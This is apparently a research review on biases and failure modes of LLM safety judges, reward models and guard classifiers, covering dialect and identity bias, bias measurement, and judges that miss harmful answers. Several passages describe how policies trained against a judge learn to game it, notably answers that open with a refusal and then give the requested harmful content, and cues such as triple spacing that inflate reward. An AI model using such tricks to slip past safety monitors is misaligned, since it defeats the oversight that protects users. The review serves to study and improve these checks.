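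*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found judges much more responsive to the policy they were given. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32–71% of judges' verdicts on records of AI agents' actions, almost all from unsafe to safe. For GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model tested, 59% of verdicts changed. The policies covered the same risks and differed only in how serious a violation had to be to count as unsafe. Applying a different threshold may conflict less with what a judge already treats as harmful than calling a request for help unsafe does.

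Responsive judges also changed their verdicts when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front flipped up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt, though GPT-5.6-sol showed no such excess.

### How far juries help

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried a jury of the larger models, a jury of the smaller ones and a jury of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose these three for their robustness, agreement with people and opposite order biases.

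The selected jury was the least biased of the three in both tests, and much less biased than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. Its advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose its members using results from the same tests. Juries improved agreement with people only slightly. The jury of larger models reached 71%, the same as Llama 3 70B alone, and the jury of smaller models reached 70%, one point above its best member.

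Voting cancels opposing biases, but two of the three selected judges favoured apologies. Suppose that two judges each pick the apologetic copy 60% of the time and otherwise declare a tie, while the third always declares a tie. If the first two err independently, they outvote the third in 36% of comparisons. If they err on the same items, they outvote it in 60%, and the jury is no better than either of them alone.

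Results from 2026 on tasks other than safety suggest that judges often share errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), enlarging a jury of identical small Qwen3 models from one member to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing models doesn't guarantee independence either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten different judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median score of several judges was not reliably better than the best single judge's score on any of seven sets of ratings.

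Some disagreements between judges are about policy, and a vote can't show which policy is right. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess answers about violence and about regulated fields such as finance. Their safety verdicts were fairly similar on violence. On the regulated topics, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most answers unsafe, on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly accepted them. A majority vote would overrule Claude Haiku 4.5 even for a company whose policy forbids that advice.

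## Unequal errors across dialects and social groups

A text's dialect or the social group it mentions can also change a safety verdict, even when neither has any bearing on harm. Researchers have measured such biases in reward models and in safety filters, but in separate studies. If filters inherit these biases from preference training, their errors should tend to affect the same groups, and in the same direction, as those of reward models.

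### Dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers used published rules to convert the prompts and answers in 1,843 non-programming examples from RewardBench. Some rules change the grammar, as in "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and others change the spelling to reflect pronunciation. The meaning should stay the same, so a reward model should prefer the same answer. But all 17 models became less accurate, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

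The individual mistakes include both harmful answers and needless refusals. One reward model preferred a refusal to the question about the PIN in mainstream English, but in the converted version it preferred an answer that gave the PIN as 1234. Another model, scoring answers to a question about where to have a sick dog put down, preferred a supportive answer in mainstream English and a refusal in African American Language. A classifier that made the first kind of error would miss harm, while one that made the second would raise false alarms, so the loss of accuracy alone doesn't indicate which to expect.

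The direction of the difference is clearer when each answer is compared with its own conversion into African American Language. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. But the conversion may introduce oddities. Linguistics students who speak African American Language rated texts converted with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them tweets with a mainstream translation. On these, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. This test also has a limitation, because reward models don't normally score tweets without a prompt. It is still unclear whether the models penalise the dialect itself or the awkward text that the rules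 produce.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested three filters for image generators and included a control for unfamiliar text. GPT-5.4 rewrote 4,616 requests for pictures, 2,216 of them harmful, in five dialects of English, which gave 23,080 prompts. The filters were NSFW-T, a small classifier built on the text encoder DistilBERT; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service, a general content filter. All the prompts ask for pictures, so the results apply to chat safety only by analogy.

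The first row below gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each filter flagged, then the percentage of harmless ones. The other rows give the changes in percentage points.

| Dialect | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 71.6 / 15.6 | 37.3 / 3.8 | 30.0 / 0.2 |
| African American Language | +16.5 / +16.8 | +15.1 / +4.3 | −3.1 / −0.1 |
| Chicano English | +4.5 / +28.2 | +7.9 / −1.0 | −1.9 / 0.0 |
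| Colloquial Singaporean English | +2.4 / +5.7 | +4.7 / +4.8 | −1.5 / 0.0 |
| Indian English | −2.2 / +0.1 | −2.7 / −2.5 | −0.2 / 0.0 |
| Jamaican English | +1.6 / −7.5 | +4.4 / +2.7 | −4.6 / 0.0 |

NSFW-T and LatentGuard flagged more prompts, both harmful and harmless, when they were written in African American Language. A classifier would do this if it inherited a lower score for the dialect. OpenAI's service instead missed more of the harmful prompts written in the dialect.

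For the control, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they changed a prompt's numerical representation as much as the dialect did. The typos barely affected NSFW-T's false alarms, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain the 28-point rise on Chicano English. It explains more of the errors at OpenAI's service, where typos alone accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points lost on Jamaican English and 1.2 of the 3.1 points lost on African American Language. Indian English had little effect on any filter, but the numerical representations of the rewritten harmful prompts were also nearly identical to those of the originals, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1.

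NSFW-T shows a bias on African American Language that matches that of the reward models. Its backbone is a 2019 text encoder that had no preference training, so the bias must come from something else.

### Words for social groups

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used the same "greatest thing ever" question to test ten public reward models, a year before the study of "Love" and "Freedom". They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2, to find the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

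Words such as "love" and "freedom" received the highest scores. One Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" lower than everything except a fragment of computer code. A Gemma-based model ranked "blacks" near the bottom, among slurs and words for violent crimes.

A group of people is an odd answer to this question, so the low scores need to be compared with human rankings. Christian and colleagues used rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts to rank higher. Among more than 7,000 items, visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, and the average correlation between their ranking and a reward model's was only 0.29, so large gaps are to be expected. The reward models also ranked "Human sexual activity" much lower than visitors did, at 5,913th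 compared with 45th, which suggests that they give low scores to sensitive topics in general.

Another result supports the same conclusion. When the researchers searched for the short answers that one reward model scored lowest, "Jews" was among them both for a question about the greatest thing ever and for one about the worst. If the model had simply learned to associate Jews with bad things, the word should have scored well as an answer to the second question. The low scores look more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all.

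Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models learn during harmlessness training to give low scores to words for minority groups, because those words may appear mostly in rejected answers. They compare this with hate-speech filters that wrongly flag words such as "Muslim" because those words appear mostly in abusive text in the filters' training data. The hypothesis is plausible, but they did not test it on the reward models' training data.

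Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked for false alarms of this kind in five moderation systems: OpenAI's service, Google's text moderation, Jigsaw's Perspective, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. The researchers collected about 568,000 texts, from online comments to film plots, and tagged those related to any of nine identity groups. For each group, they divided the false-alarm rate on harmless texts about that group by the rate on all harmless texts. In the collection that included film and television plots, Claude flagged 25% of the harmless texts about men and 8% of all harmless texts, a ratio of about 3. For systems that return a score instead of a verdict, they compared median scores.

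Every system had a ratio above 1 for at least one group. In a regression, non-Christian religions were associated with more false alarms or higher scores in all five systems. The reasons for flagging often followed stereotypes. For example, several systems tended to flag texts about disability for self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions for hate.

But texts about different groups also differ in other ways. For example, plots about men may contain more violence. One of the datasets avoids this problem by putting different identity terms into the same short phrases, such as "hug gay". The table gives the ratios for seven of the groups on this dataset. The first three columns compare false-alarm rates, and the last two compare scores.

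| Group named | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude | Perspective | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBT | 3.59 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 3.60 | 1.16 |
| Straight | 1.83 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 2.28 | 0.93 |
| Non-white | 0.00 | 1.75 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| White | 0.00 | 1.15 | 5.15 | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| Non-Christian | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 2.16 |
| Christian | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 2.16 |
| Disability | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 2.92 | 1.65 |

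These results only partly match those from the reward models. OpenAI's service and Perspective were harsh on LGBT terms, consistent with the low reward for "homosexuals", but Llama Guard and Claude were not. Claude's highest ratio was for terms for white people, whereas the reward models ranked "Black people" thousands of places lower than the website's visitors did. This mismatch is surprising because Claude, as a general assistant used as a judge, should be the most exposed of the five to preference training.

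OpenAI's column also shows how much a filter's training affects its errors. According to Proebsting and colleagues, OpenAI trained its service on template phrases like these. False alarms almost disappeared for seven of the nine groups but remained for the two defined by sexual orientation.

The audit covers only false alarms, so a filter that flagged less text about a group would do well on it even if it also missed more of the abuse aimed at that group.

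### Stereotypes and discriminatory content

A classifier also has to recognise content that harms a group. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models on this and related tasks. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and the other 11 were preference-trained policies, whose probabilities can be converted into rewards. The researchers studied five of the reward models in depth.

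On 1,183 pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer, the five models picked the safe one 84% to 92% of the time. Four of them were least accurate on discrimination, one of five types of harm, at 76% to 86%. That is 11 to 16 points below their accuracy on information hazards, such as leaks of private data. But only 161 pairs covered discrimination, and the next-weakest category was 1 to 5 points better, so discrimination's last-place ranking is less meaningful than its gap from information hazards.

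To test for stereotypes, Ghazaryan and Dönmez used 2,123 pairs from the StereoSet dataset. In one example, the context is "My professor is a Hispanic man", and the reward model scores "He came here illegally" against "He is a legal citizen". The table converts their results into the percentage of pairs in which each reward model preferred the stereotype.

| Reward model | All pairs | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
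|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 51 | 64 | 58 | 43 | 40 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 54 | 67 | 61 | 46 | 46 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 53 | 63 | 61 | 44 | 44 |
| InternLM2 7B | 41 | 52 | 48 | 33 | 33 |
| Eurus 7B | 55 | 64 | 60 | 50 | 42 |

Skywork looks neutral overall because it favors stereotypes about gender and profession but disfavors those about race and religion, and the two effects cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the opposite. On race, the models split evenly, seven each way. The religion figures are less certain because they come from 78 pairs.

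InternLM2 avoided stereotypes best, but in 56% of pairs it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotypical one that fitted the context. The other four models preferred the fitting sentence 87% to 95% of the time. But when the prompt included an added instruction to continue the text, InternLM2 preferred the fitting sentence in 87% of pairs, and its overall preference against stereotypes reversed.

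A second test of gender bias changes only a pronoun, as in "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash." Skywork scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus scored the female version higher in 65%. ArmoRM had almost no preference, although it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes in the first test. A reward model can treat "he" and "she" equally on average and still favour stereotypes. The pronoun results also depend on the prompt's wording. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence reduced Skywork's preference for the male version from 73% to 61%.

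A reward model's score on RewardBench predicts some of these results, but not gender bias. Across the 24 models with a published score, the score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on safety, moral and ethical questions. Its correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, which is not statistically significant, and among dedicated reward models it was +0.18. Higher-scoring models avoided stereotypes about race and religion more often, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52. But these correlations disappeared among models from the same backbone family, which is consistent with evidence that reward models inherit values from their backbones.

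Guard models also seem weak at recognising discrimination. In *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2026) gave three language models 37 social scenarios, such as deciding whether to recommend someone for an internship, each involving a person from one of 93 stigmatised groups. Bias was most common against groups people consider dangerous, such as gang members or people with HIV (60% of outputs), and least common against sociodemographic groups, such as Asian Americans or old people (11%).

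The researchers then screened the prompts with a guard from each model's own family. Biased outputs fell by 10.4% with Granite Guardian, 7.8% with Mistral's moderation service and only 1.4% with Llama Guard 3. The guards often failed to detect the bias in a prompt. The same features of a stigma, such as perceived danger, still predicted bias after screening.

This is the closest match in direction between reward models and guards, but the two tests are very different. The reward models chose between a safe and an unsafe answer, while the guards had to flag a single prompt. A guard's policy may not cover a question about an internship, in which case failing to flag it is not necessarily a biased judgement. Each language model had only one guard, so Llama Guard 3's poor result could come from blind spots shared with the Llama 3.1 model it was screening, a narrower policy, or a weaker guard.

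### Why a match would be weak evidence

Filters can have group biases without preference training. Proebsting and colleagues cite work from 2018, before preference-trained assistants became common, in which toxicity classifiers wrongly flagged statements such as "I'm gay".

Reward models and filters may also learn from similar people. Mire and colleagues cite evidence that tweets in African American Language are more likely to be labeled "offensive" in toxicity datasets. Raters who share the labelers' attitudes would probably mark down the dialect when comparing a chatbot's answers. The two kinds of model would then share a bias even if neither influenced the other.

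Pretraining text is another common source of unequal errors. Christian and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores to more common words. After they controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in five of the ten reward models for the "greatest thing" question and in eight for the "worst thing" question. Any classifier built on a pretrained model could acquire a similar preference, which could affect how it scores dialect spellings because they are rare in most written English.

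Kim and colleagues showed that a dialect gap can arise from the fine-tuning data alone. They trained DistilBERT to filter harmful prompts, using only standard English prompts and no preference data. Its false-alarm rates on dialect and standard English prompts differed by 11.5 percentage points on average, though the gap varied widely over ten training runs. When dialect prompts made up 1% (roughly 40 prompts) of a training set of the same size, the gap fell to 0.1 points. Real filters may need many more dialect prompts, because the harmful and harmless prompts in this experiment came from different collections and were easy to tell apart.

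Reward models and filters are therefore likely to show the same bias whether or not biases transfer between them. Suppose they would match 90% of the time if transfer occurred and 80% of the time if they only shared sources. Finding a match would then raise the odds of transfer only from 1:1 to 9:8.

An unusual bias would be better evidence than a common one that a classifier inherited its bias from a reward model. Almost any model trained on web text might penalise dialect, but the Skywork and Eurus reward models favour opposite pronouns. If a classifier derived from Skywork favoured "he" and one derived from Eurus favoured "she", shared web text would be a less likely explanation, although the backbones could still be responsible.

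None of these studies ran reward models and safety filters on the same texts. The converted RewardBench pairs would be a good place to start, since they include safe and unsafe answers in both mainstream English and African American Language. Running guard models on those answers would show whether the guard models flag the versions that reward models score lower, and whether their verdicts change on the pairs with the largest drops in reward. Versions with matched typos would separate the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar spelling.

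## How to measure the bias and its source

Researchers show that a cue changes a classifier's verdicts by comparing texts that differ only in that cue. Good methods exist for this, though rewritten texts, small samples and automated judges can all produce misleading results. To show where the bias came from, researchers would have to compare classifiers that differ only in their training, in an experiment that isolates the effect of the reward model.

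### Bias strength

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a reward model's bias strength towards a cue as the average difference in score over many counterfactual pairs:

bias strength = average of [r(x, answer with the cue) − r(x, answer without the cue)]

Here x is the prompt. If the cue raises the score by 2 in one pair and by 1 in another but lowers it by 1.5 in a third, its bias strength is 0.5. The same formula works for a safety classifier if r is the log-odds of "unsafe".

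A good test reports both bias strength and flip rate, because one can be high while the other is low. A cue might lower every harm score by 0.5 without flipping a single verdict, if no score was close to the threshold. A good test also counts the flips in each direction separately. If a cue flips ten verdicts to "safe" and ten others to "unsafe", the flip rate looks high but the bias has no overall direction.

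### What else a rewrite changes

Researchers usually ask a language model to add or remove the cue, and the rewrite often changes other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews, using a starting vowel as a cue that should have no effect on the score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make those reviews start with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one case, the FsfairX reward model scored the original −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6. The typos explain the two-point difference, but comparing the scores would suggest that the starting vowel caused it.

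Rewriting the text twice solves this problem, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did so in their tests of five features. When GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that started with a vowel, the typos did not return, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect, which is zero. For an answer without the cue, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. As Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60.

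Double rewriting gives the right answer if the side effects of rewriting don't depend on whether the language model is adding or removing the cue, and if they affect the score separately from the cue. Some cues also make no sense for some texts. For example, when GPT-4o had to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, it asked about folding them "annoyingly the same size".

When rewriting answers for safety tests, the language model may also soften the harmful content. If it does so in the first rewrite, both versions will be softer, and the side effect cancels out as intended. But the softer text may not be harmful at all, so people need to relabel the rewritten answers before counting a change from "unsafe" to "safe" as a miss.

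Conclusions about real reward models depend on the method. When Reber and colleagues simply compared long answers with short ones, length appeared to have a much larger effect than it did with double rewriting. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also tested a reward model that NCSOFT designed to reduce several of FsfairX's biases. Its improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and it may have begun to penalise complexity, which would be another case of correcting one bias and introducing a different one.

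### Control edits

Inserting a fixed sentence avoids these problems because it leaves the harmful text unchanged. The test still needs control sentences, like those Feng and colleagues used when they inserted refusals.

A fair control must also allow the same number of attempts, as theirs did, because trying more sentences can only raise the share of harmful answers that get past a guard. With GuardReasoner 1B as the guard, that share was 10.0%, 13.2% and 17.4% for the three refusal sentences tried separately, while 21.7% got past with at least one of the three.

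A refusal's position in the answer can matter even more than its wording. On the Aegis2 test set, Llama Guard 3 1B failed 8.1% of the time when the refusal came at the start and 39.1% of the time when it came at the end. Testing a guard only with refusals at the start can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

Partial cues can show which part of a sentence matters. When Feng and colleagues tested WildGuard with incomplete refusals, the failure rate rose from 4.6% for "I cannot" to 10.0% for "I cannot fulfill" and 21.4% for the full refusal sentence.

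### How certain a flip rate is

In the refusal test, the 8B Nemotron guard's failure rate of 5.57% amounts to about 16 of 282 harmful answers. Another 282 answers of the same kind could easily have given a different rate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.0557 and n = 282, the centre is 6.2% and the margin is 2.7 points. The interval runs from about 3.4% to 8.9%.

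The simpler textbook interval, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events. If a guard had no flips in 282 answers, the textbook interval would have zero width, implying certainty. The Wilson interval would run from 0 to 1.3%. Across one million harmful answers, a true rate of 1.3% would mean 13,000 failures.

Because the refusal and the control sentence are tested on the same answers, checking whether their intervals overlap isn't enough to compare them. The comparison depends on the answers that flip with one sentence but not the other. If six answers flip only with the refusal and five only with the control, the difference could easily be due to chance, but with counts of 25 and five it almost certainly isn't.

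These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. They are calculated as if the items were independent, but several answers to the same prompt are not. They also leave out the variation from retraining the guard with a different random seed, so a claim about a training method needs several training runs, however many items each run is tested on.

### Searching for unknown cues

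A counterfactual test can only find a bias towards a cue that somebody thought to test. Wang and colleagues automated the search for new ones:

1. They wrote 20 topics, such as requests for help with unethical behaviour, and had language models generate prompts for each.
2. Six open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.
3. Another language model compared the answers to each prompt and proposed features that might explain the scores. The researchers didn't tell it that they were looking for biases, because it might then have listed well-known ones.
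4. A rewriting model added each proposed feature to sampled answers. The researchers measured the feature's bias strength and had a referee, Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose the better version in each pair.
5. They kept the features with the best combination of high reward and low approval from the referee, asked a language model for four variations on each, and tested again. The search ran for five rounds.
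6. They tested the survivors on new prompts, with three different rewriting models.

A feature counted as a bias if it raised the average reward but the referee chose the version with the feature less than half the time. Seventeen candidates reached the final test for Skywork-V2-8B, the Llama-based Skywork model from the earlier bias tests, and ten met both criteria.

Putting three spaces between words had the strangest effect. In answers about politics, it raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on which model rewrote the answers, although the referee preferred the spaced-out version only 2% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1.2-point gap predicts that people would choose the spaced-out version 77% of the time. Triple spacing raised the reward by 2.4 points when users wanted a conspiracy theory affirmed, but lowered it by 3.7 points for workplace emails.

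The search reached this feature indirectly. A typo in one sampled answer prompted the idea that spelling errors might matter. These errors lowered the reward, but variations on the idea led to repeated words, then extra spaces, and finally triple spaces.

When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the reward rose if the answer described mistakes that get people caught. In one example, the rewritten answer refuses to explain how to sneak into a cinema but then mentions that people give themselves away by acting nervous near the ticket takers. A classifier that thresholded this reward could rate that refusal as safer than one without the added information. The effect was 1.9 and 1.6 points with two of the models used to rewrite answers, but only 0.1 with the third.

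To save money, Wang and colleagues used the original answer as the version without the feature, so their pairs have the single-rewrite problem. Using three rewriting models protects against the quirks of any one of them, but not against changes that all three tend to make, such as correcting typos. This probably doesn't matter for triple spacing, but it could matter for features that take a sentence or more to add.

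### What an automated search can miss

Wang and colleagues tested recall, the share of real biases that the search finds, by planting three known biases: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They added a bonus to the reward for each feature, along with random noise, and checked whether the proposing step named the feature. It could still do so when the noise was much larger than the bonus, which suggests that it partly lists conspicuous features regardless of how they affect the reward. It worked best when only some of the sampled answers had the feature, and poorly when nearly all or nearly none did.

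Each recall figure comes from only ten trials. Eight successes out of ten would give a 95% Wilson interval of 49% to 94%. The test also covered only the first round of proposals, so the recall of the whole search is unknown.

A search that starts from ordinary assistants' answers will probably miss some rare features that matter for safety classifiers, such as an apology followed by dangerous instructions. Later variations might produce this combination, as they produced triple spacing, but a developer would do better to add such answers to the starting sample.

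The search also depends on its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the judge shares a bias with the reward model, it will approve of the cue and the search will discard it. The search could miss sycophancy in this way, since earlier tests found that several general language models favoured sycophantic answers far more than people did. The search can also label a reasonable preference a bias if the judge disagrees with it. For example, one of the ten confirmed biases is suggesting a mental health professional to someone whose belief in a conspiracy theory is causing distress.

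*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses an answer key instead of a referee to test proposed biases in language models used as judges. It keeps a bias only if adding it to wrong answers makes the judge choose those answers more often. On questions with objectively correct answers, the biases found for a Llama 3.1 8B judge raised its average error rate from 41.7% to 52.5%. But the method accepts any increase, however small, so a rewrite with no real effect would pass nearly half the time by chance. Measuring the increase in errors on the same questions used to select the biases also exaggerates it. Harm is harder to label objectively than mathematics answers, so a safety version of this search would need human labels.

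Many proposed explanations also fail a more demanding test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes two answers with different rewards and a feature that might explain the gap. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its reward. Across three reward models, only 35–38% of GPT-4o's proposals passed both parts. The paper's own models, trained on the results of such tests, did somewhat better, at 38–48%.

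### Testing a safety judge before and during training

Training a policy against a safety judge also searches for cues, because it makes any error that earns a high reward more common. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge before and during such training. The judge, Jev, is a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers a question about a text with a probability and no explanation. Developers can accept its confident verdicts and send the rest to a more expensive judge. The researchers set the cut-off at 93% confidence, the lowest level at which confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration examples.

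The weak point of this arrangement is that a harmful answer never reaches the second judge if Jev passes it with at least 93% confidence. On 267 answers from WildGuardTest that people had labelled harmful, Jev made 30 of these confident misses. It made no confident false alarms, so a policy would have only one kind of error to exploit. Raising the cut-off to 99% would reduce the confident misses to about five, but Jev would then send 63% of all answers to the second judge.

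Jev was well calibrated, with an error of only 1.4 percentage points. When Lee and colleagues appended a simple reassurance (an opinion, a claim of authority or a claim that the answer was safe), at most 1.7% of its "harmful" verdicts flipped, and none of the confident ones did. A newer version of Jev made 29 confident misses on the same answers. Rescoring all 4,324 test items cost 14 cents, so a developer can afford to repeat these checks after every update.

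The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B chat models with Jev's verdicts as the safety reward. Other guards labelled the policies' answers for measurement only. Two measures show what happened to the harm that Jev passed with confidence:

share of passed harm = confident misses / harmful answers

amount of passed harm = confident misses / all answers to harmful prompts

In the main Llama run, the proportion of harmful answers fell from 10.3% to 3.0%. The share of harmful answers that Jev passed rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, but these passed harmful answers fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers. Training reduced the harm that Jev could detect by a larger proportion than the harm it couldn't. A developer who looked only at the share of harmful answers passed would conclude that the policy was exploiting Jev, although users would have received fewer undetected harmful answers.

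The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was significant in seven of them. Other rewards gave worse results. The table compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150–299 for two Llama runs per reward.

| Reward | Guard used for measurement | Share of passed harm (%) | Amount of passed harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | Qwen3Guard | 14.3 → 18.1 and 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 and 1.74 → 1.30 |
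| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | Qwen3Guard | 14.1 → 23.9 and 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.41 → 3.93 and 2.00 → 3.74 |
| WildGuard's probability | Qwen3Guard | 3.1 → 55.2 and 1.5 → 33.0 | 0.27 → 0.21 and 0.16 → 0.21 |
| WildGuard's probability | GPT-OSS | 9.7 → 66.0 and 8.7 → 58.5 | 0.95 → 2.01 and 1.18 → 1.54 |

With the yes-or-no verdict, an answer earned 1 if Jev put the probability of harm below one half and 0 otherwise. The amount of harm that Jev passed rose significantly in both runs. But the policies did better than the original model on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, where the success rate of attacks fell from 28.7% to about 16–17%. Someone who checked only this benchmark would have approved the reward. Part of the explanation may be that the policy learns by comparing eight answers to the same prompt, and in 92% of these groups all eight earned the same reward. When the reward used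 the probability instead of the verdict, this happened in 70–75% of groups.

The WildGuard runs connect this kind of training to the refusal shortcut. Most of the answers behind the rise measured with GPT-OSS open with a refusal and then give the requested content. The policy had learned much the same trick that Feng and colleagues tested by hand. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, so the amount looked flat when measured with Qwen3Guard. But the rise was significant in only one of the two runs, and nobody checked these answers by hand.

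Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from the end of two runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. Of the 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as at least controversial, the final human labels marked only eight as harmful. The guards used for measurement therefore overstated the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine. The two people often disagreed, and they never both labelled a confident miss harmful. The levels in the table are probably too high, and the audit can't confirm the changes over time because it covered only the final steps.

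### Using one classifier to check another

A second classifier helps only if it catches harmful answers that the judge missed. Lee and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the same 267 harmful answers, with each guard set to send on as many uncertain cases as Jev did. Llama Guard 3 made 29 confident misses, 15 of which were also among Jev's 30. WildGuard made 33 and shared 16 with Jev. If Llama Guard 3 and Jev erred independently, they would share only about 30 × 29/267, or three. A developer who assumed independence would therefore expect Llama Guard 3 to let through about a tenth of Jev's confident misses, but it let through half.

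Stronger judges didn't solve the problem. The human audit found ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one, the same one in both cases. Ten answers are too few for a precise estimate, but a larger study of other tasks, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar pattern. When Jev was most confidently wrong about how well a text met a written criterion, other language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of the cheaper language models improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the cut-offs were chosen in hindsight.

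Monitors can also share weaknesses with the model they watch. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares harmful requests that a model refused with ones that it answered. In all eight categories of harm, four guards taken together caught the refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as the answered ones. Guards are needed most for the answered requests, because the model's own refusals don't block those. Some of the gap may be because the answered requests in each category were milder.

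Classifiers can miss the same answers because those answers are hard to recognise as harmful, so this evidence doesn't show that their errors came from a common source. If a fifth of harmful answers are hard to recognise, and every classifier misses half of those and 1% of the rest, each classifier misses 10.8% of harmful answers. Any two classifiers will then share about 46% of their misses, even if their misses are otherwise independent. That is close to what Lee and colleagues found, and the disagreement between their human labellers suggests that some of the answers were borderline.

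The useful figure for a developer is the second classifier's recall on the first one's misses, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. Measuring that recall requires human labels on answers that the first classifier passed. The labeled set has to include a random sample of the answers that both classifiers passed, since no automated check will flag them.

### An experiment that isolates the reward model

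The following experiment is a proposal, not a published study. It would test the bias transfer hypothesis for preference training by building the same safety classifier from four versions of one language model:

| Starting point | Training before the safety labels |
|---|---|
| Pretrained | Ordinary text only |
| Instruction-tuned | Ordinary text, then example answers, but no preference pairs |
| Balanced reward model | The instruction-tuned model, then preference pairs in which the cue wins half the time |
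| Biased reward model | The instruction-tuned model, then the same pairs with labels that favour the cue |

The comparison between the two reward models matters most because they would differ only in the labels on one small group of pairs. A difference between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions could have many causes.

To plant the bias, the researchers would start with 100,000 preference pairs that don't contain the cue. These should include comparisons of harmlessness, so that a high reward partly indicates a safe answer. They would then add 1,000 pairs, each containing an answer and a copy with the cue inserted. The copy with the cue would win 50% of these comparisons for the balanced reward model, and 75% and 95% for two biased versions. By the log-odds formula, the ideal bonuses for the cue are 0, 1.1 and 2.9. All three reward models would be trained on the same texts, so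 exposure to the cue alone couldn't explain a difference between them.

A thousand pairs should be enough, because earlier researchers changed a reward model's preference for lists with at most about 500. But the researchers would still have to measure the strength of each reward model's bias before going further, because a model that hasn't learned the planted bias can't transfer it.

The experiment needs at least two cues. An apology is realistic, but the language model may already associate apologies with safety. It has no such association with a remark about the weather at the end of an answer, so a classifier that treated that remark as a sign of safety would almost certainly have learned this from the planted labels.

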